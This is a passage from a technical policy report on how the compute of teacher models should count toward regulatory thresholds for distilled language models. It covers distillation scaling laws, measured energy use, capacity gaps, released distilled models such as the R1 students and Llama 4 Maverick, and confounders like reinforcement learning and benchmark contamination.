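Erben and colleagues argue that rejection sampling makes a consistent count impossible. One developer might keep the best of 10 generated answers, while another keeps the best of 100. The same training example could then have taken ten times as much compute in the second case, and no one could tell from the text.

This is a good argument against assigning a standard compute figure to each training example, and it rules out estimating compute from the finished dataset alone. But a developer that runs its own teacher model can log the tokens read and written for every request, including those whose answers are discarded, so it needs neither a standard figure nor the acceptance rate. Chip-hours also include rejected samples, and Erben and colleagues recommend them as the main measure. Variable rejection rates are therefore a reason to keep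 logs, but they don't prevent a rule from counting discarded samples, as the EU's does.

The argument is stronger when the data comes from somewhere else. Someone who downloads the paired version of UltraFeedback sees two answers per prompt and has to check the original project to learn that there were four. Erben and colleagues also point out that UltraFeedback's answers came from 17 models, but their claim that many of these are closed, with undisclosed compute, is too strong. Cui and colleagues list three commercial models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Bard) and 14 open models whose sizes are mostly in their names.

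Undisclosed model sizes matter less for generation and grading than for training. Even if every model involved had a trillion active parameters, writing and grading UltraFeedback's answers would have taken about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP by the token count above, or 0.013% of the EU threshold. There is no such simple upper limit for the compute used to train the 17 models. Adding up their training totals would count some base models more than once, because ten of the 17 belong to the LLaMA series.

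Logs alone are not enough to determine which discarded samples belong to the student. Suppose a developer generates a trillion tokens with a badly worded prompt, discards them all and starts again. Those tokens could count as rejected samples or as a failed experiment, which Erben and colleagues would leave out. A rule that counts a batch in full if any of its output reaches the student, and ignores it otherwise, would give results that depend on batch size. If each problem were its own batch, the rule would leave out the compute spent on every problem the teacher failed to solve, so a developer close to a threshold would have a reason to define its batches that way.

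## How much student training a teacher saves

Generation and grading can take more compute than training the student, so it matters how much the student gains from them. One way to measure the gain is by how much ordinary training, on text alone, would produce an equally good student. In controlled experiments, mostly with small models, the result depends heavily on which parts of the teacher's compute researchers include.

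### A scaling law for distillation

The largest controlled study is by Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on a few billion to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities. One set of runs paired six teachers with students of many sizes at fixed levels of student compute. Another paired students of four fixed sizes with teachers that differed in both size and training data.

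The team first fitted a law for ordinary training, using 73 runs:

L(N, D) = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

L is the loss of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens, and E is the loss that no model can get below. They then fitted a second law to 697 distillation runs:

L_S = L_T + (1 / L_T^c₀) × (1 + (L_T / (L̃_S × d₁))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) × (A′ / N_S^α′ + B′ / D_S^β′)^γ′

L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. The first law gives L̃_S, the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. N_S is the student's parameter count and D_S is the number of tokens it trains on. The other symbols are fitted constants.

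| Constant | Ordinary training | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| A, A′ | 3,355 | 2,243 |
| B, B′ | 18,186 | 24,181 |
| α, α′ | 0.408 | 0.321 |
| β, β′ | 0.431 | 0.637 |
| γ, γ′ | 0.452 | 0.764 |
| E | 1.220 | |
| c₀ | | 2.549 |
| c₁ | | 522.6 |
| d₁ | | 1.315 |
| f₁ | | 0.090 |

The last bracket of the distillation law shrinks as the student grows or trains on more tokens. A lower teacher loss reduces the first term, L_T, but increases the two factors before that bracket, because a better teacher is harder to imitate.

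Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss, so neither appears in the law. By the fitted constants, a teacher with 7.75 billion parameters and 155 billion training tokens has a loss of about 2.0, and so does one with 4 billion parameters and about 420 billion tokens, so the two should produce equally good students. The smaller teacher takes about 40% more compute to train but only about half as much to supply soft labels.

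Both laws fit the measured losses to within about 1%, but a small error in loss corresponds to a much larger error in compute. Under the ordinary law, lowering a loss of 2.0 by 1% takes roughly 30% more compute.

### Which costs to include

Busbridge and colleagues estimate the total compute of distillation as

FLOPs ≈ 3F(N_S)D_S + F(N_T)(δ_T^Lgt D_S + δ_T^Pre 3D_T)

- F(N) is the FLOP a model with N parameters uses in a forward pass over one token, usually about 2N. The team used a more exact expression because the usual one is inaccurate for small models with long contexts.
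- N_S and D_S are the student's parameters and training tokens, as before.
- N_T and D_T are the teacher's parameters and training tokens.
- δ_T^Lgt is 1 if the count includes running the teacher to get its probabilities (its logits), and 0 if not.
- δ_T^Pre is 1 if the count includes training the teacher, and 0 if not.

With F(N) = 2N, the three terms are the compute for training the student, generating the soft labels and training the teacher. The formula has no grading term because soft-label distillation on existing text needs no grading. The two switches give four totals for the soft-label version of the example model.

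| Situation | δ_T^Lgt | δ_T^Pre | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher exists and its probabilities are already stored | 0 | 0 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| The teacher exists but has to run over the student's text | 1 | 0 | 1.96 × 10^25 |
| The developer trains a teacher and reuses its stored probabilities for many students | 0 | 1 | 3.96 × 10^25 |
| The developer trains a teacher for this student alone | 1 | 1 | 5.56 × 10^25 |

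Distillation from an existing teacher produces a better student than ordinary training with the same compute, up to a level of compute that rises with the student's size. This holds even if the compute count includes running the teacher. Beyond that level, the two methods reach the same loss because the student's size limits what it can learn. This assumes a well-chosen teacher. If the teacher is poorly matched to the student, ordinary training reaches a lower loss once the student has enough training tokens.

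According to the fitted law, a student with 500 million parameters reaches a loss of 2.4 with about three-quarters of the compute of ordinary training, and one with 10 billion reaches 2.2 with about half. The paper's appendix labels these figures as including the teacher's training. That is probably a mistake, because the same appendix shows that distillation always takes more compute than ordinary training when the teacher's training counts. The figures make sense if the only teacher compute they include is for running it. In slides for a 2025 conference, Busbridge and colleagues put the largest saving at a factor of three.

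If the developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training gives a better student at every compute budget except very large ones, where distillation matches it. Busbridge and colleagues put this a little more cautiously in their published abstract, calling ordinary training "generally preferable" in this case.

Applying the law to the example model requires extrapolating to about 40 times as many tokens as any run in the study. The law gives the student a loss of 1.705 with soft labels and 1.716 without. To reach 1.705 by ordinary training, the student would need about 45 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, which would take an extra 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The teacher's forward passes take 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times what they save. But the two losses differ by only 0.6%, less than the law's usual error, so the true saving could be zero or several times larger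 than this estimate.

The best teacher also depends on which compute is counted. If only running the teacher counts, the best teacher is small and trained for as long as possible. In the team's calculations, the optimal number of training tokens for the teacher rose to the maximum they allowed, 10^17, which is far more text than exists. If only training the teacher counts, the best teacher is larger and trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. If both count, it is only slightly larger than the student. Training a 400-billion-parameter teacher therefore makes sense in the example only because the teacher has uses besides producing the student.

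### Measured energy

Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, measured electricity instead of estimating FLOP. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters as students, with the 32-billion-parameter model from the same family as the teacher. They trained each student in three ways: on the original answers in public datasets, on answers the teacher wrote to the same prompts, and on the teacher's probabilities. A student's quality score is its benchmark scores as a share of the teacher's, averaged across benchmarks.

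| Student | Original answers | Teacher's answers | Teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.0 kWh, quality 0.69 | 16.7 kWh, 0.71 | 16.9 kWh, 0.70 |
| 7 billion | 19.5 kWh, 0.90 | 28.3 kWh, 0.79 | 28.4 kWh, 0.78 |
| 13 billion | 34.6 kWh, 0.99 | 40.7 kWh, 0.85 | 42.5 kWh, 0.82 |

Running the teacher took about 11 kWh whatever the student's size. The distilled students stopped improving sooner, which saved 1 to 4.5 kWh of training each. Lambert and Luccioni calculate how many students have to share the teacher's output before the total energy breaks even:

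N* = energy to run the teacher ÷ (energy to train one student ordinarily − energy to train one distilled student)

The answer is 10 or 11 students at 1 billion parameters, about 6 at 7 billion, and 3 or 4 at 13 billion. These figures make distillation look better than it is, because at the two larger sizes the distilled students are clearly worse than the ones they replace.

The comparison is also flawed in the other direction, because the "original" answers in the mathematics and programming datasets are themselves distilled, mostly from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model than the 32-billion-parameter teacher. This probably helps explain why the students trained on them did so well, and the energy totals leave out what DeepSeek-R1 used to write them. The experiment is therefore closer to a comparison of two teachers that counts only the 32-billion-parameter model's energy.

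Other researchers count different costs. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) counts running the teacher and training the student, but not training the teacher. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) fixes its students' training budgets, at up to 10^22 FLOP, and trains them on text from a rewriting model that took about 10^23 FLOP to train. When such studies report that one method is more efficient than another, the result applies only to the costs they counted.

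### When a better teacher makes a worse student

Busbridge and colleagues observed that as the teacher improves, the student improves at first and then gets worse, an effect called the capacity gap. The table shows this effect, calculated from the fitted constants, for a student with one billion parameters and 250 billion training tokens. Ordinary training would give this student a loss of 2.19.

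| Teacher's loss | Student's loss |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | 2.23 |
| 2.0 | 2.17 |
| 1.8 | 2.19 |
| 1.6 | 2.24 |

The best of these teachers produces the worst student. The last two rows are extrapolations, since no teacher in the experiments had a loss much below 1.9. However, the team also observed the effect directly in smaller students.

Busbridge and colleagues argue that the gap between teacher and student depends on how well each can learn, which includes how much data each has had. Earlier work had attributed the gap to size. In a small artificial task, they kept the teacher's size fixed and trained it on more data, and its student eventually got worse.

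They also prove that the effect occurs in a simple mathematical model. Suppose the correct answer is a sum of many simple functions. The teacher combines the first m of them and the student combines the first n, with a limit on the total size of each model's coefficients. While m is less than n, increasing m reduces the error of both. Once m exceeds n, the teacher uses part of its limited total on functions the student lacks, which leaves smaller coefficients for the functions they share. The teacher's error keeps falling, but the student's rises. Language models are far more complicated, so the proof shows only that a capacity gap can arise this way. In their experiments, students matched their teachers' probabilities less and less closely as the teachers improved.

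Something similar happens when students learn from written reasoning. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 teachers write solutions to the same 5,000 mathematics problems. They fine-tuned five students on each teacher's solutions and tested them on four mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average scores for some of the teachers and students.

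| Teacher | Total parameters | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 91.1 | 77.1 | 47.3 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 88.3 | 66.7 | 40.7 | 22.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 32 billion | 85.2 | 77.4 | 52.0 | 33.0 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14 billion | 72.7 | 54.1 | 35.2 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4 billion | 87.3 | 76.8 | 51.8 | 33.3 |

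The four-billion-parameter teacher worked about as well as DeepSeek-R1 for the largest student and better for the two smaller ones. DeepSeek-R1 uses about nine times as much compute per token, even though it activates only about 37 billion of its parameters for each one. The comparison holds the number of problems constant, not the compute, and some teachers write longer solutions than others. Four of the five students were Qwen models, which may favour Qwen teachers.

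Yang and colleagues propose a better predictor than the teacher's size or score. For each solution, they run the student over the text and calculate

average rank of each token ÷ average of −log q(token)

where q is the student's probability for the token, and the rank is 1 if the student thought that token the most likely, 2 if second, and so on. A low ratio means that the student would rarely have written the text itself but found its tokens among the plausible options. Across the teachers, this ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the students' results. Since it depends on the student, the same text can be valuable for one student and poor for another.

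Stronger teachers sometimes help a great deal. In *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling* (2026), students learned to write proofs that programs are correct. A student trained on examples from Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 39% of the test problems within 100 attempts, while one trained on examples from the lighter o4-mini solved 15%. Neither teacher's size is public, so the benefit per FLOP is unknown. The task is hard enough that a weak teacher may have little to teach.

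More computation by the same teacher can also make the student worse. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a nine-billion-parameter student was trained on recordings of Gemini 3 Pro carrying out tasks on websites. The student completed 41.5% of test tasks when the teacher had a reduced thinking budget and 24.4% when the budget was high. The paper suggests that, with the high budget, the teacher did more of its reasoning out of sight and wrote only summaries for the student to learn from. If so, the hidden reasoning increased generation compute and made the data worse.

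### Weak and strong teachers with equal compute

Most comparisons between teachers give each the same number of problems or samples, which lets the larger teacher use more compute. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, gave a weak and a strong teacher equal generation compute instead. If solutions are about equally long, the weak teacher can write more of them:

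solutions from the weak teacher = solutions from the strong teacher × (strong teacher's parameters ÷ weak teacher's parameters)

The main pair of models was Google's Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B, so the smaller model wrote three solutions for each one by the larger. At the low budget, the smaller model wrote 3 solutions per problem and the larger wrote 1. At the high budget, they wrote 30 and 10. The problems came from MATH, which contains competition problems, and GSM-8K, which contains school-level word problems. The team kept only solutions with the correct final answer, fine-tuned each student for the same number of steps on either model's solutions, and tested it on new problems.

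The weak teacher's data was usually better. The gains below are relative, so a rise from 30% to 31.8% correct counts as 6%.

| Student | MATH, low budget | MATH, high budget | GSM-8K, low budget | GSM-8K, high budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.0% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| Gemma2-9B | 3.8% | 2.0% | 1.5% | about 0 |
| Gemma2-27B | 5.8% | 4.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

With more attempts, the weak teacher solved more of the MATH problems at least once (by 11 percentage points at the low budget and 6 at the high one) and found a wider variety of correct solutions. It also reached correct answers through faulty reasoning more often, by 7 percentage points in a human check of 50 solutions from each model. But when a Gemini model graded the students, those trained on the weak teacher's data used faulty reasoning no more often than the others.

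The study's largest gain, 31.6%, comes from a different experiment, which matched price rather than compute. Bansal and colleagues compared Gemini 1.5 Flash with the stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The sizes of both models are secret. Flash cost $0.30 per million output tokens and Pro $10.50, so Flash wrote 35 solutions for each one by Pro. Gemma-7B scored 31.6% higher when trained on Flash's solutions than on Pro's, Gemma2-9B 14.4% higher and Gemma2-27B 10.9% higher. Prices include profit margins and may not reflect compute closely. But training on Flash's solutions still gave higher scores than training on Pro's when Flash wrote only 5 solutions per problem, by 19.1%, 9.8% and 5.7%. That result would hold at equal compute if Flash used at most a fifth as much compute per solution as Pro.

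The weak teacher's advantage depends on having a reliable way to reject wrong answers. When the team used the Gemma data without an answer key, the strong teacher's data was slightly better, whether they kept every solution or had a model pick out the correct ones. With the Gemini pair, the weak teacher's data was still better without an answer key. Results on programming were mixed. At the high budget, Gemma-7B learned more from the strong teacher, while Gemma2-9B learned more from the weak one. When both teachers wrote the same number of solutions, the strong teacher's were better. Using more compute per solution improved quality, but on these problems it usually helped less than using that compute for more attempts would have.

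These results are all for fine-tuning on a few thousand problems. For pre-training, Niklaus and colleagues found little benefit from using models larger than about one billion parameters to rewrite text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) also reports that the gains from synthetic data eventually stop growing as the generator improves, and that stronger students gain more from the same kinds of synthetic data.

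Using other models to shorten a teacher's reasoning adds to the compute counted as generation and reduces the compute counted as the student's own training. In *Compress-Distill* (2026), other models rewrote a teacher's solutions to 12–30% of their original length. This made training 2 to 7.6 times faster, but students of every size were less accurate.

### What this means for attribution

These experiments give no fixed ratio between generation compute and the student training it saves. A FLOP of teacher compute may save several FLOP of student training, save almost none, or make the student worse, depending on the teacher, the student, the task and whether someone can check the answers. A regulator could weight generation compute at, say, one half, but no single weight would fit the results above. Counting it in full is simpler, but the total would then measure how much compute the developer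 used and be a less reliable guide to what the student can do.

A rule that counts generation but not the teacher's training, like the EU's, could encourage developers to use a smaller teacher and train it for longer. Busbridge and colleagues found this choice best when only the compute for running the teacher is counted. Replacing the 7.75-billion-parameter teacher described above with the 4-billion-parameter one would halve the reported generation compute and leave the student's predicted loss unchanged. The extra compute would go into training the teacher, which the rule does not count. The rule would only strengthen an existing incentive, because smaller teachers are already cheaper to run. Counting the teacher's training compute would remove this added incentive, but the scaling law does not show how to divide that compute when other students and users share the teacher.

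All these inferences rest on evidence from well below the legal thresholds. A model at the top of Busbridge and colleagues' ranges, with 12.6 billion parameters and 512 billion tokens, would take about 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP to train, or 0.4% of the EU threshold. Their scaling law also covers only loss on web text. That loss tracked their students' scores on simple English tests, but most of the models did little better than chance on GSM-8K and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The scaling law therefore provides little evidence about the reasoning and technical skills that concern regulators, and a small difference in loss could accompany a large difference in those skills.

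The law also covers only soft labels. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to apply to students that learn from written text, but they did not test this. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the law also does not cover students that learn from their own writing. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies that case, but it compares training methods after the student has changed by the same amount, because some methods change the student more than others with the same compute. It therefore does not show how much student training a FLOP of the teacher's scoring replaces.

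## Small models trained on stronger models' outputs, and the thresholds they fall below

Developers have released distilled models much larger than the students in most controlled experiments. These models show how capable a student can be while its own training compute stays below a legal threshold. They are weaker evidence than controlled experiments of how much of that capability comes from the teacher, because developers rarely train an otherwise identical student without one.

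### Five distilled models

The table covers five models from 2025 whose developers published their size and number of training tokens and disclosed that they had a teacher model. The compute figures come from the usual rule for estimating training compute. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, on which guessing scores 25%. The last column gives an earlier leading model whose developer reported a score at least as high.

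| Model and release date | Teacher | Own training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 | GPQA Diamond | Earlier frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 35% | 62.1% | o1-preview, September 2024 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 15% | 59.1% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B, March 2025 | not named by Google | 2.3 × 10^24 | 23% | 42.4% | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 |
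| Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | Llama 4 Behemoth | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22% | 69.8% | o1-preview, September 2024 |
| Qwen3-8B, April 2025 | Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B | 1.7 × 10^24 | 17% | 62.0% | o1-preview, September 2024 |

All five are well below the EU threshold, and none reaches 4% of the American states' threshold of 10^26. They trailed the frontier on this benchmark by four months to a year. They are old by December 2026 standards, and newer small models are very likely stronger, but they are useful here because their developers published the numbers needed to calculate their compute.

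The five learned from their teachers in different ways. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, fine-tuned existing Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions by its reasoning model R1. Google and Meta used the teacher's probabilities during pre-training. Alibaba pre-trained Qwen3-8B without a teacher, then trained it first on a larger Qwen3 model's written answers and later on that model's probabilities for answers Qwen3-8B had written itself.

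A single benchmark is thin evidence of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark is

σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α describes how widely the difficulty of its tasks varies, and σ keeps the result between 0 and 100%. Fitting this to all the scores at once puts every model on one scale, even if two models never took the same test. The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year.

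OpenAI's "mini" models do well on this scale. GPT-4o-mini scores 1.66 and GPT-4o scores 1.77, a gap of about two and a half months of frontier progress. o4-mini scores 2.47 and o3 scores 2.51, a gap of about one month. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) treats the mini models as distilled from the larger ones and calls it plausible, based on their speed, that they have several times fewer parameters. OpenAI has not published the mini models' sizes or training compute, so they cannot go in the table.

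### Adding the teacher's compute

The next table adds all of the teacher's training compute to each student's total, without dividing it among the teacher's other uses. This makes some of the models look large, as expected if the missing compute explains why they look small.

| Model | Own training (10^24 FLOP) | Teacher training (10^24 FLOP) | Sum (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 3.5 | 4 | 7.5 |
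| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 1.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 | 4.8 or 6.9 | 6.5 or 8.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.2 | about 52 | about 54 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.3 | unknown | unknown |

Both R1 students stay below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP even on this very broad count, because R1 was below it too. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP. It puts OpenAI's comparable model, o1, at ten times that, but calls the o1 figure a "speculative guesstimate". Generating the training data adds little. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1. With 37 billion active parameters, R1 would use about 3 × 10^20 FLOP to generate them, or 0.003% of the threshold. Even if DeepSeek discarded 99 answers for each one it kept, the total would be only 0.3%.

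The total depends on which earlier models are counted. Alibaba used earlier 72-billion-parameter models to write some of Qwen2.5's pre-training data. Training the general-purpose model took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and including it would bring R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to about 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU threshold. Qwen3-8B would also exceed the threshold if both of its possible teachers were counted.

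Llama 4 Maverick is the clearest case of a model whose own training compute is small compared with its teacher's. The teacher, Behemoth, has 288 billion active parameters. If Behemoth trained on the 30 trillion tokens that Meta described, its training took about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, over twenty times as much as Maverick's. Generating soft labels for Maverick's 22 trillion tokens would take another 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which alone exceeds the EU threshold of 10^25. But Meta trained the two models together, a method called codistillation. For most of the text, the forward passes Behemoth needed for its own training also produced Maverick's labels. If the compute used to generate labels counts, whether Maverick exceeds the threshold therefore depends on which model those shared passes are attributed to.

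Gemma 3 27B could fall on either side of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If its teacher labelled all 14 trillion training tokens, the compute for that labelling and for Gemma's own training would together reach the threshold with a teacher of about 275 billion active parameters. Google has not said how large the teacher was.

Written answers for fine-tuning add far less compute, even in large amounts. Epoch AI suggests the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from interactions with Claude. Even if Claude had a trillion active parameters, generating those tokens would take 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2% of the EU threshold.

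### The case that a narrow count misleads

In an essay with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI argues that as distillation becomes more common, a compute threshold that counts only the student's training run risks missing more models that are as capable as those it was meant to catch.

The size of this effect depends on how much of a student's own training compute the teacher replaces. Suppose a distilled student is as capable as an ordinary model trained with k times its compute. Students below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP could then be as capable as ordinary models trained with up to k × 10^25 FLOP. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B would match an ordinary model trained at the EU threshold if k were about 2.9, and one trained at the American threshold if k were about 29.

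Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes training several times more compute-efficient across a broad range of skills, but doubts that the gain is as large as tenfold. The largest saving in the controlled experiments was about threefold. On these figures, a student like this one could plausibly match an ordinarily trained model at the EU threshold, but not one at 10^26. Epoch AI bases its guess on patchy evidence, including Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit on distillation's contribution.

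A second argument is that counting only the student's compute gives a developer near a threshold a reason to put more compute into the teacher instead. In the example model, training the teacher on 30 trillion tokens rather than 15 trillion would take an extra 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times the student's training compute. The student would probably learn from a better teacher, but its own total would remain 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

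The definition gives developers an incentive to shift compute to the teacher, but there is little sign so far that this has changed what they do. They already had a strong commercial reason to distill. Shifting compute is also less attractive where the same law covers the teacher, because a large enough teacher will cross the threshold itself. The incentive is strongest when the law does not cover the teacher, for instance because its developer never releases it and the law applies only to released models, or because it belongs to someone else.

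### The same base model with and without a teacher

The five models' results might come from reinforcement learning, better algorithms or data, or benchmarks that overstate their ability, so none of this shows that the teacher made the models as good as they are. The best test is to train copies of one base model (a model that has only been pre-trained) in different ways. DeepSeek did this with Qwen2.5-32B, distilling R1 into one copy and giving another more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without a teacher. The table also includes R1 and the smaller students. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and the problems used are from 2024.

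| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
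| Qwen2.5-1.5B, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The two 32-billion-parameter models started with the same pre-training, so pre-training data and architecture cannot explain the gaps of 26 points on AIME and 7 on GPQA Diamond. The distilled 14-billion-parameter model also beat the 32-billion-parameter model trained without a teacher on all three benchmarks, with less than half the pre-training compute. This is good evidence that learning from R1 helped. The 7-billion-parameter model's results are harder to interpret, because DeepSeek started from a version that Alibaba had already trained further on mathematics.

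The comparison does not show that a teacher was necessary. In March 2025 Alibaba released QwQ-32B, trained from the same base model mainly by reinforcement learning, and reported a score of 79.5% on AIME, higher than DeepSeek's distilled model and about the same as R1. Alibaba did not fully describe the examples it used to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, so these may have come from a teacher. But the result suggests that DeepSeek's weaker outcome with reinforcement learning was partly due to how well the method worked at the time.

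Alibaba ran a similar comparison on Qwen3-8B, starting from a student that had already learned from a teacher's written answers and scored 55.0% on AIME. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% and took 17,920 chip-hours. Learning from the teacher's probabilities raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 chip-hours. The gap was smaller on GPQA Diamond, where reinforcement learning reached 61.3% and learning from the teacher's probabilities reached 63.3%. The tenfold saving excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which is the compute in dispute.

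### Reinforcement learning as a rival explanation

Reinforcement learning can raise capability sharply while adding little to a model's compute total, with or without a teacher. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably made by training GPT-4o further. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on the hardest MATH problems, although o1 also benefits from reasoning for longer before it answers. Epoch AI thinks the added training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models.

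In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the pre-training loss of Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Reinforcement learning does not affect this loss, so the figures separate pre-training from reinforcement learning more clearly. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 presented them alongside scores on Anthropic's internal capability index in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI measures loss on different text, so losses are comparable only within a company.

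| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The three Claude models have the same loss, but their scores differ by more than 10 points. The legal case for counting compute relies on lower loss bringing more capability, but that link is unreliable in these models.

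Attributing the teacher's compute to the student would not fix this. A regulator could count every FLOP used to produce o3's training data and still underestimate o3's capabilities if its reinforcement learning produced unusually large gains for the compute it used.

Distillation and reinforcement learning overlap as explanations, though, because a student can inherit what its teacher learned by trial and error. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, improved from about 10% to 71% on AIME over 8,000 steps. According to Epoch AI, this took a fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model. Students of R1 got much of the benefit of similar training without repeating it, and counting only their own compute leaves that training out.

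### Better algorithms and better data

Training methods also improve for all developers. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, so a developer can reach last year's capability with about a sixth of the compute. Gemma 3 27B scored lower on GPQA Diamond than Claude 3 Opus had a year earlier. Anthropic has not published Opus's training compute, but if it was about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP or less, progress at that rate would be enough to explain Gemma's result without any additional gain from distillation.

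Algorithmic progress is a harder explanation to apply to the R1 students. Four months of progress at that rate saves less than half the compute, and the same-base comparison holds pre-training methods fixed. But R1 itself supports the algorithmic explanation. If Epoch AI's rough estimates are right, DeepSeek came close to o1 on several benchmarks with a tenth of the compute. A developer that efficient can stay under a threshold without distilling anything into a smaller model.

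Estimates of algorithmic progress may include gains from distillation, so they cannot be used to determine how much each cause contributed. If a researcher records only the student's own compute, anything the student gained from a teacher looks like an improvement in efficiency. The sixfold figure may therefore partly reflect compute that narrow counts omit. Gains from data quality are hard to separate for the same reason, since a teacher's worked solutions are better data but are also the product of another model's training.

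### Contaminated benchmarks and narrow skill

A model can score well on a test because it saw the test during training. Mingqi Wu and colleagues checked for this in 2025 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base of one of the R1 students. When they gave it the first 60% of each problem in a widely used selection from MATH, it completed more than half of the problems word for word. It could not do this at all on a newer set of problems. High MATH scores for models in this family are therefore poor evidence of general ability.

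Contamination may help explain why Epoch AI found such different compute savings on different benchmarks when it compared models distilled from R1 with other models. Distillation seemed to cut the pre-training compute needed by a factor of several on GPQA Diamond and by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH. Epoch AI found the difference suspicious and warned against relying on particular benchmarks. The comparison between two copies of Qwen2.5-32B is safer because both were pre-trained on the same text.

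Small students can be strong in one area and weak in others, which is the more serious problem for the claim that omitted compute hides a generally capable model. The smallest R1 student scores 83.9% on MATH, 13 points below its teacher, but 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, not far above guessing. A regulator who looked only at mathematics would conclude that a model trained with about 2% of the EU threshold's compute was close to the frontier of early 2025. Epoch AI would be "pretty surprised" if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities.

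The mini models are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. But Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge. Combining benchmarks, as Ho and colleagues do, only partly solves this problem, because a single capability score hides uneven abilities and depends on which benchmarks are included.

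Regulators are concerned about particular dangerous skills, such as finding software vulnerabilities, and a student model that has only one of them could still deserve scrutiny. The benchmarks above cover mathematics and science questions, so they don't directly measure those skills.

### Anthropic's figures for Claude

Kaplan's post also disclosed, as 机器之心 reported, that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which puts them below the American states' threshold. The strongest Claude models could be among the exceptions.

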